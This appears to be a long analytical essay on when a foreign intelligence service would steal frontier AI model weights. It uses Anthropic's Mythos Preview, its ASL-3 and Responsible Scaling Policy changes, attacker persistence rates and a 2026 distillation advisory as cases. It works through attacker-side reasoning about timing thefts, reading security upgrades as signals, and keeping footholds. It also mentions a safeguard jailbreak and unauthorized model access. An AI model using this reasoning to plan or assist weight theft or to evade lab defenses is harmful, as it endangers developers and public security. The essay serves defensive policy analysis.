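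The order lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted partners," in the words of a letter quoted by CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026), and on June 30 it lifted the controls altogether. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. DW reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

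The order confirmed to a foreign service that Washington took the model very seriously. But it came more than two months after the announcement, and the jailbreak that prompted it was a weakness in the safeguards, which is little evidence of how capable the model was.

### The clues Chinese commentators used

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions from Chinese media and analysts, found that few loudly doubted Anthropic's claims. The commentators based their conclusions mainly on how the company was selling the model.

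Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, called Mythos the first model that a company had not immediately offered to outside programmers. It expected leading companies to keep more of their best models to themselves, which would prevent trailing laboratories from distilling those models and make it hard even to learn how they worked. A state whose laboratories trail would then have more reason to steal weights but less information about which ones to steal.

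Cyber Zen Heart, a popular technology account, thought the new product tier mattered more than any single benchmark result. Anthropic had been selling Claude in three sizes, with Opus the largest, and the leaked documents described the new tier as "larger than Opus." Cyber Zen Heart reasoned that Anthropic would need another price band only if the new model was much better than the old ones.

Once their free credits ran out, Glasswing participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview. Cyber Zen Heart calculated that this was about 67 percent more than Opus 4.6 cost, and took it as evidence that prices can rise when a model is good enough. The calculation appears to use the price of an older Opus model, in which case the real increase was larger.

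Other Chinese analysts, at the consulting firm IDC, warned that Glasswing's members could find and repair flaws with a tool that Chinese companies could not use, and that the gap might widen. An anonymous security researcher said that Mythos would mainly make hacking easier for people with little skill. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that by August officials in Beijing feared the United States could use such models as offensive weapons.

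The restricted release, the tier and the price all came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful. The restricted release is the most convincing of the three, because a company gives up sales when it holds back its best product. But Anthropic might also have restricted the release because it didn't have enough computers to offer a very large model to everyone. One of the articles in ChinaTalk's collection mentions that Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement.

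A well-resourced intelligence service would also have had clues that commentators lacked.

| Clue | When it was available for Mythos Preview | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data center construction and hiring | Months or years ahead | Reflects a company's plans as a whole, not the quality of one model |
| Insider at Anthropic | During training, or by February 24 | The state must already have the right person |
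| Insider at a partner company | March | Partners may know little about how the model was built |
| Leaked drafts | March 26 | A state can't count on such accidents |
| Restricted release, new tier and price | April 7 | The developer chooses all three, partly for commercial reasons |
| Benchmark scores | April 7, with outside tests later | The tests may be too easy, or use an outdated version |
| Using the model directly | April 7 for the forum group, June 9 for the public | Safeguards may hide the most important abilities |
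| Government restrictions | June 12 | They come late, and may concern something other than capability |

The earliest clue is the construction of a very large data center, which nobody can hide. This might have helped outsiders recognize Mythos, because the model's size seems to account for much of its ability. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the earlier trend once one allows for its size and the time that had passed, though he does regard the renewed ability to build larger models as a break. An outsider who knew that Anthropic was training a much larger model might therefore have guessed roughly how good it would be. But data centers also serve customers and run experiments, so a satellite photograph would not have revealed the model's size. By August the Financial Times had reported an industry estimate that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters,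 the individual numbers that make up the weights.

Hiring is harder to interpret. A company that suddenly recruits many experts in a field such as cryptography may be about to make progress in it, but leading laboratories are growing quickly and recruit in most fields at once.

Only an insider can give early warning that includes details about a particular model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, warned that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about American companies' internal models than US officials. Anthropic's promise to let federal authorities test its models before release should make that less likely, but it also means more people will know about unreleased models, which gives foreign intelligence services more people to recruit.

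### Whether Mythos was worth stealing

Chinese commentators were right that Mythos Preview was a large advance in one kind of hacking, building working exploits from known flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks that mostly test this skill. The version that Glasswing participants received scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

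Mythos Preview's advantage was easy to miss at first. Some tests used an early version that was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several benchmarks, and the gap became clear only when researchers published harder ones. In May, The Information (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found that a newer version of Mythos could carry out attacks that the earlier one could not. A foreign intelligence service relying on the first published scores could easily have concluded that OpenAI had an equally good model.

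It is less clear that Mythos was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 percent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, whose maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws were serious.

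AI hacking ability was also improving quickly before Mythos. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes Claude Opus 4.6 as a notable jump in hacking ability when Anthropic released it in February. A state with only one chance at a theft might reasonably have stolen Opus 4.6 that month, just as Anthropic's staff were starting to use Mythos, a much better model.

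Competitors soon came close. Before the export controls ended, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. It also reported that a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was level with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model than Mythos, at working as an agent. In late June, 360 Security in Beijing and Sakana AI in Tokyo launched what they presented as alternatives to Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which is said to rival some of the best American models, according to The Business Times. By early August Alibaba had published results that put its newest model roughly level with Fable 5.

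Most of these comparisons come from the companies themselves or cover general ability, so they do not show that any Chinese model could match Mythos at hacking by August. The simulated break-ins from November are better evidence, but they suggest a later date. In those tests, a DeepSeek model came within eight percentage points of OpenAI's restricted model.

Mythos Preview was therefore probably not a decisive model. A copy stolen in April might have given China several months of better hacking, which an intelligence service would value highly, but by November 9 Anthropic had released three stronger versions. Anthropic judged in April that the model did not speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, though it was less confident of this than it had been about any earlier model. A state that used its only chance at theft on Mythos would have acted on the year's most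 prominent warning and obtained a model that its own companies were soon approaching.

### Abilities nobody had measured

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it did not know everything the model could do. Almost four months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used the model to find two new attacks on cryptographic methods, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital documents that is meant to resist quantum computers. The other was on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

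Willison (2026) notes that the model worked for 60 hours, at an estimated cost of $100,000, and that the researchers mainly had to encourage it not to give up. The researchers and three universities created a new benchmark for this kind of work as part of the project, so nobody could have looked up Mythos Preview's score on it in April.

Such discoveries are a reason to steal a model before its value is clear. Breaking codes is a central task for many intelligence services, and a service that had copied Mythos Preview in April could have tried it on problems Anthropic had not yet thought to test. But the service would have risked losing its access for abilities the model might not have had.

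A model that a company uses only internally is even harder to assess from outside. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems used in encryption, though it posed no immediate threat to existing systems. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude AI Models Discover New Way To Crack Encryption Mathematics* attributes the method to unreleased Claude models. Unlike Mythos Preview in April, these models had no public price or product tier from which outsiders could infer their value.

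The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* lists the hints outsiders still had: vague social media posts by employees, claims by researchers that they had seen the findings, and alarmed talk among cryptographers. An intelligence service with good cryptographers might have worked out what sort of discovery to expect. But the hints were about results, and the models that produced those results must already have existed for some time.

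### Predicting the model or recognizing it afterwards

A foreign intelligence service would have found it very hard to predict Mythos Preview a year ahead, but easy to recognize it once Anthropic had announced it. Recognizing the model is usually enough for a state that already has access to the developer's network, because the weights are still there to steal after the announcement. Anthropic, for example, was still using Mythos Preview for research in July.

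The later a thief recognizes the model, the less time it has to use a stolen copy before China has something comparable. The table below estimates that time, assuming the theft takes one month from the day of recognition. The first estimate ends on August 4, by which time Alibaba had reported scores close to Fable 5's. The second ends on November 7, when the earlier trend in hacking ability would have reached the level of Mythos Preview.

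| What alerts the service | Date | Months of use until August 4 | Months of use until November 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider reports internal use | February 24 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Leaked drafts | March 26 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Announcement | April 7 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Press report of the British tests | May 13 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| US export order | June 12 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

An intelligence service with no spies at Anthropic would have lost only about a month and a half by waiting for the announcement, and might have lost even less, because the earliest thief would have copied an unfinished model. If that model resembled the early version Epoch AI reviewed, it was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. For a model like Mythos, the critics are therefore mostly right that a state can recognize its target in time. A slower theft would change this. If copying the weights took three months, as in the later part of *AI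 2027*, a service alerted by the announcement would have had the model for less than a month by August 4.

Recognizing a big advance is easier than knowing whether a bigger one will follow soon. A state that needs a model for a specific purpose, such as breaking into a particular kind of network, can take the first one that is good enough. But a state that wants to overtake the United States in AI needs to predict how good the next generation will be. It could not have learned from the announcement of Mythos Preview what Anthropic would be using internally by November.

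A state that waited for public signs would be too late if the developer could gain a decisive advantage within weeks. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. If the model had sped up the company's progress tenfold, a copy stolen on the day of the announcement would have been more than a year of ordinary progress behind. To steal such a model in time, a state would need an informant inside the company or enough access to watch the model being trained.

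## Security upgrades as signals: Anthropic's ASL-3 and later policies

Some AI companies publish policies that require stronger security once a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability defined in the policy. This lets a company spend the most effort protecting its most dangerous models. But a foreign intelligence service can read the policy too, and may take an announced upgrade to mean that the company thinks a model matters and that the service's current method of access will soon stop working.

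Security upgrades and restricted releases, like that of Claude Mythos Preview, are both clues to a model's value, but an upgrade also affects when a state would steal. In the mathematical model, a state has less reason to wait if its access is less likely to last. In the earlier example, where models double in value each generation, persistence is 0.7 and the discount rate is 0.9, a 20 percent chance of new defenses shutting the state out removed almost all the advantage of waiting. An upgrade meant to protect the decisive model could therefore prompt a theft shortly before the upgrade takes effect.

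Anthropic is the best test case for this idea because it has published such a policy since 2023 and made a major upgrade under it in 2025.

### The activation of ASL-3

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. These are separate from RAND's SL1 to SL5, but ASL-3, like SL3, was designed mainly to stop criminals and ordinary insiders. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

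In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes filters against misuse and more than 100 new security controls. The company began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held its model weights, required a second person to approve access to the weights, and allowed only approved software on employees' devices. About 5 percent of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks.

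A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could do this, though it had not determined that it could. After releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it did not yet know whether they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them, and to start learning what worked.

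A foreign service could infer from the ASL-3 upgrade that Opus 4 was Anthropic's most advanced model, but the launch had already made that obvious. The test results were more informative, because they showed that Opus 4 did substantially better on weapons-related tests than Claude Sonnet 4, which did not come close to the threshold and stayed under the weaker standard. But a state with its own weapons laboratories has little use for a model that helps beginners, and these tests did not measure whether Opus 4 could speed up AI research.

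The announcement also gave a state little reason to hurry. ASL-3 was meant to protect against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted hacking by states. It excluded state programs aimed specifically at Anthropic, because the company expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those programs' ability to do harm. It also excluded employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, an exclusion Anthropic had widened earlier that month. A state that had recruited such an employee could conclude that Anthropic did not claim to be able to stop it.

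Some of the ASL-3 controls would still hinder any thief. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary and expected to tighten them until an intruder could hardly copy the weights unnoticed. An attacker planning to wait could see that theft would become harder, but could not tell when.

In October 2024, seven months before activating ASL-3, Anthropic published a list of the security measures it was planning for that level. A state that wanted the models of that period therefore had advance notice and a reason to act before the company finished the work.

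There is no public evidence that any attacker acted on this signal. That is only weak evidence that none did, since such operations rarely become public. The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview may have been a response to its restricted release, but no security upgrade seems to have prompted it.

### When an upgrade is informative

The economist Michael Spence developed the basic theory of signaling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't directly see an applicant's ability, but they can see whether the applicant has a degree. If a degree takes less effort for able people, it may be worthwhile only for them, and employers can then use it to identify them. Economists call this a separating outcome. In a pooling outcome, everyone gets a degree, so employers learn nothing from it.

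Unlike a job applicant, an AI company does not want to send the signal. An attacker can still interpret a security upgrade the way an employer interprets a credential, but the upgrade is informative only if the company treats important and unimportant models differently.

Suppose a state expects one model generation in ten to be decisive, and the company would upgrade its security for a decisive model 90 percent of the time. The table shows what the state should conclude, depending on how often the company upgrades for ordinary models.

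| Chance of an upgrade for an ordinary model | Chance that a model is decisive if the company upgrades | Chance that it is decisive if the company does not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

When a company upgrades its security as a precaution, its announcements become less useful to an attacker. Anthropic's own uncertainty also limited what a spy could have learned in May 2025. An informant at the meeting where the company chose ASL-3 could not have reported whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, because nobody there knew.

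The last column is less reassuring for the defender. Even if the company upgrades for 60 percent of ordinary models, the state can be fairly confident that a model left under the old protections is not decisive, and can save its access for a later one. A missing upgrade could be as useful to a state deciding whether to wait as missing physics papers were to Flyorov when he drew his conclusion about the atomic bomb.

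By early 2026, ASL-3 no longer singled out one model. In its February Risk Report, a new kind of regular safety assessment, Anthropic required ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. A state could use this to rule out weaker models, but not to tell which of the stronger ones was worth stealing.

The report also listed ten notable controls on the weights. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the next report, lists the same ten. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 between the two reports, so anyone looking only for new entries on the public list would have missed both models. The company may have strengthened the controls without changing their names.

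### Fewer promises, more reports

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. The new version separates the steps Anthropic planned to take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

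In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. It supported a long laboratory study of biological risks, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. If a company waited for proof before upgrading its security, the attacker might get the signal one model generation late.

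The post repeated RAND's 2024 judgment of SL5 and cited that level as an example of a safeguard that a single company might be unable to provide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but it also asks developers to show that states could not cause catastrophic harm with stolen weights. Stealing a decisive model would surely be a top-priority operation, and only SL5 is meant to withstand operations of that kind.

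Anthropic did not promise even SL4 for its own models at that threshold. It planned ambitious security research and close monitoring of its internal AI development. Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had "almost no meaningful commitments" left about releasing models. The criticism is fair with regard to accountability, but the change also made Anthropic's behavior harder for an attacker to interpret, because no rule now links a specific security level to a specific ability.

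The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied security levels more clearly to capabilities. It recommended SL2 for models that could help people with little expertise build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google. These were recommendations for the whole industry, and Google's own adoption could depend on what other developers did. Outsiders can check a company's conduct against thresholds like these more easily than against Anthropic's newer policy. But a spy who learned that Google was moving a model to SL4 could guess that the model was able to automate AI research.

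Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, sets a threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, automation is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's pace had a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which includes values both below and above a doubling. So the company may again be unable to say exactly when it has crossed the threshold.

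Even without a promised upgrade, the policy creates other events that a foreign service could watch for:

- If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses much greater risks from automated research or from serious misbehavior than any model it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.
- It must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk. The company has also been running trial reviews that the policy did not require, so the presence of a reviewer proves little.
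- If it has such a model, or soon will, and is clearly ahead of every competitor, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk.

The commitment to delay could also help a thief, because if the developer paused, the thief would have more time to steal the model and the stolen copy would stay current for longer.

The August Risk Report revealed the existence of one internal model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees used this model heavily and that it was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it did not intend to release. A foreign intelligence service could learn from a public document that Anthropic had a model better than its products, although it could not tell how much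 better.

### A public timetable

The most useful public information for a patient attacker may be in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals introduced in version 3.0. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic considers it plausible that its AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is to broadly harden its internal systems against theft and tampering, and it aims to have made a strong majority of the planned improvements by July 1, 2027.

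If both dates are right, a model worth waiting for could exist for several months before the hardening is finished. The state would not have to interpret an upgrade, because the roadmap gives a possible date for the model and another for the stronger defenses. Early 2027 is only a possible date for the model, and Anthropic will presumably complete many of the improvements well before July. But a state that had expected to wait until 2028 would have reason to reconsider.

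The dates can also change. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of retired targets, shows that in May the company postponed the first phase of a study of isolated networks from May 15 to September 30, 2026, so that staff could work on the broad hardening first. It doubted then that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In October, after testing prototypes, it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. An attacker who relied on the May statement could have overestimated how much time remained.

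Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. A state with a recruit at the company could probably get the full version.

### Making an upgrade less informative

A developer can try to hide which model matters, hide that its defenses are about to improve, or both.

| Remedy | Does it hide which model matters? | Does it avoid warning that access may end? | Main cost |
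|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade early | Mostly | No, but only lesser models exist at the time | Years of extra expense and slower research |
| Protect all models alike | Yes | No | Expensive protection for models that don't need it |
| Announce after completion | No | Yes, for outsiders | The public can't follow the work |
| Withhold details | Partly | Partly | Outsiders can't judge the security |

Upgrading early is the best of these options if the company can manage it. A state that sees its access closing several generations before the decisive model has to choose between stealing a lesser model and probably getting nothing. Anthropic upgraded somewhat early with Opus 4, but only against weaker attackers. Upgrading early against states would be much more expensive, and Anthropic has built test environments partly to find out how much extreme security would slow its researchers. Slower research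 would also reduce the lead the company is trying to protect.

An early upgrade also has to stay in place. In 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if it found that a model did not need them. Removing them would have revealed to attackers that the model was less important than they might have thought.

Giving all models the same protection would put the company in the bottom row of the earlier table. This is easy for company-wide measures, such as security keys and approved software, but impractical for isolation, because customers use Anthropic's main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. A company could instead isolate every large new model from the start of training until its release, however promising the model looked. Spies could then learn nothing from a model's location, though they could still learn from its test results.

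Announcing a security upgrade only after completing it works best against attackers who depend on public information. It would do least against a patient state that already has access inside the company, because that state could notice the new controls as employees began to use them. It might also see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, which the company shares with at least 200 employees. Keeping the timing secret would also leave the public with no way to tell whether the work was on schedule.

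A company can also announce an upgrade but withhold the details. Version 3.4 allows Anthropic to remove material from its Risk Reports for reasons that include public safety and protecting trade secrets. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aim to give a brief reason. Even disclosing that a redaction exists can help an attacker. The February report marked one next to a specific control, which showed where the sensitive information was. In August, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic withheld caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six. That is safer, but readers can't tell whether the caveats are trivial or describe serious gaps. Outside reviewers with access to the full text could judge them, but more people would then know the secrets.

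None of these remedies removes another incentive that Anthropic identified in August. Stricter customer checks and stronger barriers to distillation make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison. A state that loses legitimate or disguised access to a model may decide to steal it even if the protection of the weights hasn't changed.

### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits what AI companies can keep secret by requiring frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company defines its capability thresholds and what cybersecurity practices it uses to stop insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights without permission.

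The law does not require a particular security level or a list of controls. A developer may redact information to protect its cybersecurity, its trade secrets, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, so it could finish an upgrade, revise its framework and only then tell the public. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. The public has no right to see these summaries.

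New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required large developers to publish a redacted description of their protections against unauthorized access, including by sophisticated attackers. New York later amended the act to follow the California law more closely, with a similar requirement for unreleased weights. Neither law requires a company to announce security upgrades in advance, so Anthropic publishes target dates for its security work by choice.

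The rules for reporting thefts are narrower. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a state could copy a decisive model without the developer having to report it under that provision. A June 2026 policy proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights. If companies had to report every such theft, officials could at least compare the dates of thefts and announced upgrades to see whether attackers had been responding to the upgrades.

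## What delay is worth when the thief chooses the moment

A state that can choose when to steal a model can respond to better security by stealing sooner, waiting longer or giving up. Delay is therefore useful only if it still makes the state lose time or access when it decides to act. That depends partly on how long states keep their access and what they do with it before they act.

### What attackers held and how they used it

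*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an espionage campaign in the United States whose victims included technology companies. Google's security staff had been investigating the intrusions since March 2025. Suspected Chinese groups installed a hidden program, BRICKSTORM, on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. The intruders went unnoticed for 393 days on average.

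| Case | What the attacker held | For how long | How the attacker used or lost it | Did it recognize the moment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (fiction) | Spies and network access at OpenBrain | Years | China stole Agent-2, which alerted the company, and lost its last spy six months later | Partly: the much better Agent-4 appeared seven months later |
| Soviet atomic espionage | Scientists such as Fuchs | About seven years in Fuchs's case | The spies passed on secrets throughout | The spies did, but the government waited for Hiroshima |
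| EternalBlue | A secret flaw in Windows | Several years | The NSA used it, then gave it up when it feared a leak | There was no single moment |
| Volt Typhoon | Access to American infrastructure | At least five years at some victims | Exposure cost the group many footholds, and it replaced some of them | The crisis has not come |
| BRICKSTORM | Access to technology and law firms, among others | 393 days on average | The intruders copied email and code along the way | There was no single moment |
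| Mythos Preview, through a contractor | Use of the model, without its weights | About two weeks | The group used the model until Anthropic cut it off | Yes, on the day of the announcement |

The two-week figure comes from ai.rud.is, whose summary of Anthropic's August risk report appears to cover the same incident. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the two weeks passed before the company knew.

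These cases are good evidence that a state can keep access for years, but poor evidence that it would leave something valuable untouched while it waited. Only the fictional China passed up a model it might have stolen. Volt Typhoon held back an attack that would have gained China little in peacetime, and the other attackers used their access while they had it. Long-term access often serves ordinary spying. In August 2025, CISA and its partners warned of a sustained Chinese espionage campaign to gain long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world. However, cases of silent waiting would rarely become public.

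### Three meanings of delay

Defenders who talk about delaying a theft may mean postponing the first one. As the critics point out, this does not hinder a state that did not plan to steal anything so soon. Postponement still helps against criminals and against states that want whatever model is current.

The leading companies' security may not delay a theft much anyway. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times story that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded in August that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states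 with new zero-day exploits.

Defenses can also cause delay by making the operation take longer once it has begun. While a state waits for the decisive model, it can prepare by recruiting employees, learning the layout of the laboratory's network and building data centers. But it can't copy weights that don't exist yet or fully adapt its own systems to a model it has never seen. Defenses that lengthen the preparation therefore achieve little against a patient attacker, while a limit on outgoing data still delays it after the model is finished.

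The remaining kind of delay shortens the time a state can keep access it already has. If a laboratory keeps finding intruders, replacing equipment and cancelling old accounts, access gained today will probably be lost before the decisive model exists. Each month of waiting gives the laboratory another chance to remove the intruder, so this works best against the attacker who waits longest.

A patient attacker therefore defeats only the first kind of delay. The critics are right about that kind, but it doesn't follow that all delay is worthless.

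### How long held access lasts

If a state has the same chance of losing its access every month, its chance of still having access after *n* months is (1 − monthly chance of loss)^n. At a 3 percent monthly chance of loss, the state has a 48 percent chance of keeping its access for two years. At 10 percent, it has an 8 percent chance.

A state can improve its odds by keeping several footholds. Five independent footholds, each with an 8 percent chance of surviving, give a 34 percent chance that at least one survives. Footholds are rarely independent, though, because an investigator who finds one will look for more. If each discovery has a 20 percent chance of exposing all the rest, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 15 percent. If each discovery has about a one in three chance of exposing the rest, the state is no better off after two years with five footholds than with one.

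*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, investigated in 2025. Intruders in espionage cases had been inside for a median of 122 days, which corresponds to a loss of about 16 percent a month if the rate is constant. BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days corresponds to about 7.5 percent a month.

The table combines these rates with the chance of stealing the wrong generation. The last column shows how many times as valuable as today's model the decisive model would have to be to justify waiting 24 months. It assumes that the state has an even chance of choosing the right generation, gains nothing from a wrong choice, can steal only once and does not discount later gains. These assumptions and the loss rates in the first four rows are illustrative.

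| Access | Still usable after 6 months | Still usable after 24 months | Value needed to justify waiting 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One foothold, 3% lost each month | 83% | 48% | 4.2 |
| One foothold, 10% lost each month | 53% | 8% | 25 |
| Five independent footholds, 10% each | 98% | 34% | 5.9 |
| Five footholds, 10% each, with a 20% chance that a discovery exposes the rest | 60% | 15% | 14 |
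| One foothold at BRICKSTORM's average | 63% | 16% | 13 |
| One foothold at the 2025 espionage median | 35% | 2% | About 130 |

The measured rates probably understate how long access lasts, because they include only intrusions that somebody found. An intruder who has been inside a company unnoticed since 2022 is missing from both figures. Intruders also restore access they lose. Yoder and colleagues found that the groups typically worked through one foothold and kept at least two others as backups. In one case, the intruders planted a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun investigating and set it to stay silent until a date months ahead.

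The groups did not reuse malware samples or control addresses across victims, so a discovery at one company gave few clues to finding them at the next. By contrast, the FBI identified large numbers of Volt Typhoon victims. Avoiding reuse helps a thief less when only one company has the decisive model, because all the useful footholds are then in the same network, where a single investigation may find them.

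A state that steals the wrong generation may still gain something. Stealing too early gets it a weaker model and probably ends its access, while stealing too late may get it an even better model but gives the developer longer to use its lead. A state that is unsure therefore has some reason to err on the late side, but waiting also increases the risk of losing access before the theft. If the chance of still having access falls by 10 percent a month, waiting another four months cuts it by about a third.

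These figures all depend heavily on how far away the decisive model is. If a state expects it in six months and loses 10 percent of its access a month, the model needs to be worth only about 3.8 times as much as today's to justify waiting, rather than 25 times. Anthropic's roadmap gives early 2027 as a possible date for AI that automates the work of large research teams. A state that takes that date seriously may not need to keep its access for very long.

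### How far behind the stolen copy falls

The longer the operation takes, the older the copy will be when the state can use it. Suppose stealing the weights and adapting them to the state's own computers takes five months. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If this continues, that length will have grown by a factor of 2^(5 ÷ 3.6), or about 2.6, by the time the copy is usable.

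If the state has prepared well and needs only three months, the factor is about 1.8. If the laboratory's limits on outgoing data stretch the operation to nine months, it is about 5.7. The calculation does not depend on when the theft begins, so if the pace of progress stays the same, a laboratory that postpones a five-month theft by two years leaves the thief just as far behind the frontier.

Task length is only a rough guide to strategic value, and a copy does not get worse as newer models appear. For a state that needs a fixed level of ability, the better comparison is with what its own companies can build. A 2026 estimate put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so a theft that took five months would give China the model two months before its own companies could match it. If the laboratory delayed the theft by another two months, China would do as well by waiting for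 those companies.

Two months with a decisive model might be enough for a cyber strike, but probably not for a lasting lead in AI research. The calculation also depends on Chinese companies being able to match the model at all, which is less certain if the American developer keeps its methods secret.

### What the thief gives up by waiting

On the same assumptions, China loses little by leaving the early models alone, because stealing today's model would also put it only two months ahead of where its companies would otherwise be. A country that is two years behind, or that can put a stolen model to work in a few weeks, would lose much more by waiting, so it has more reason to steal early.

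The loss also depends on what else the state can get in the meantime. Banerjee notes that an attacker able to steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. A state waiting to steal the weights would have those secrets, freely released models and whatever its companies could learn by distillation.

### The distillation advisory

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave a much more detailed account in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

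The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it has significantly shortened the time they need to build models. The companies allegedly used gray-market intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and tried to copy the best abilities of each American model.

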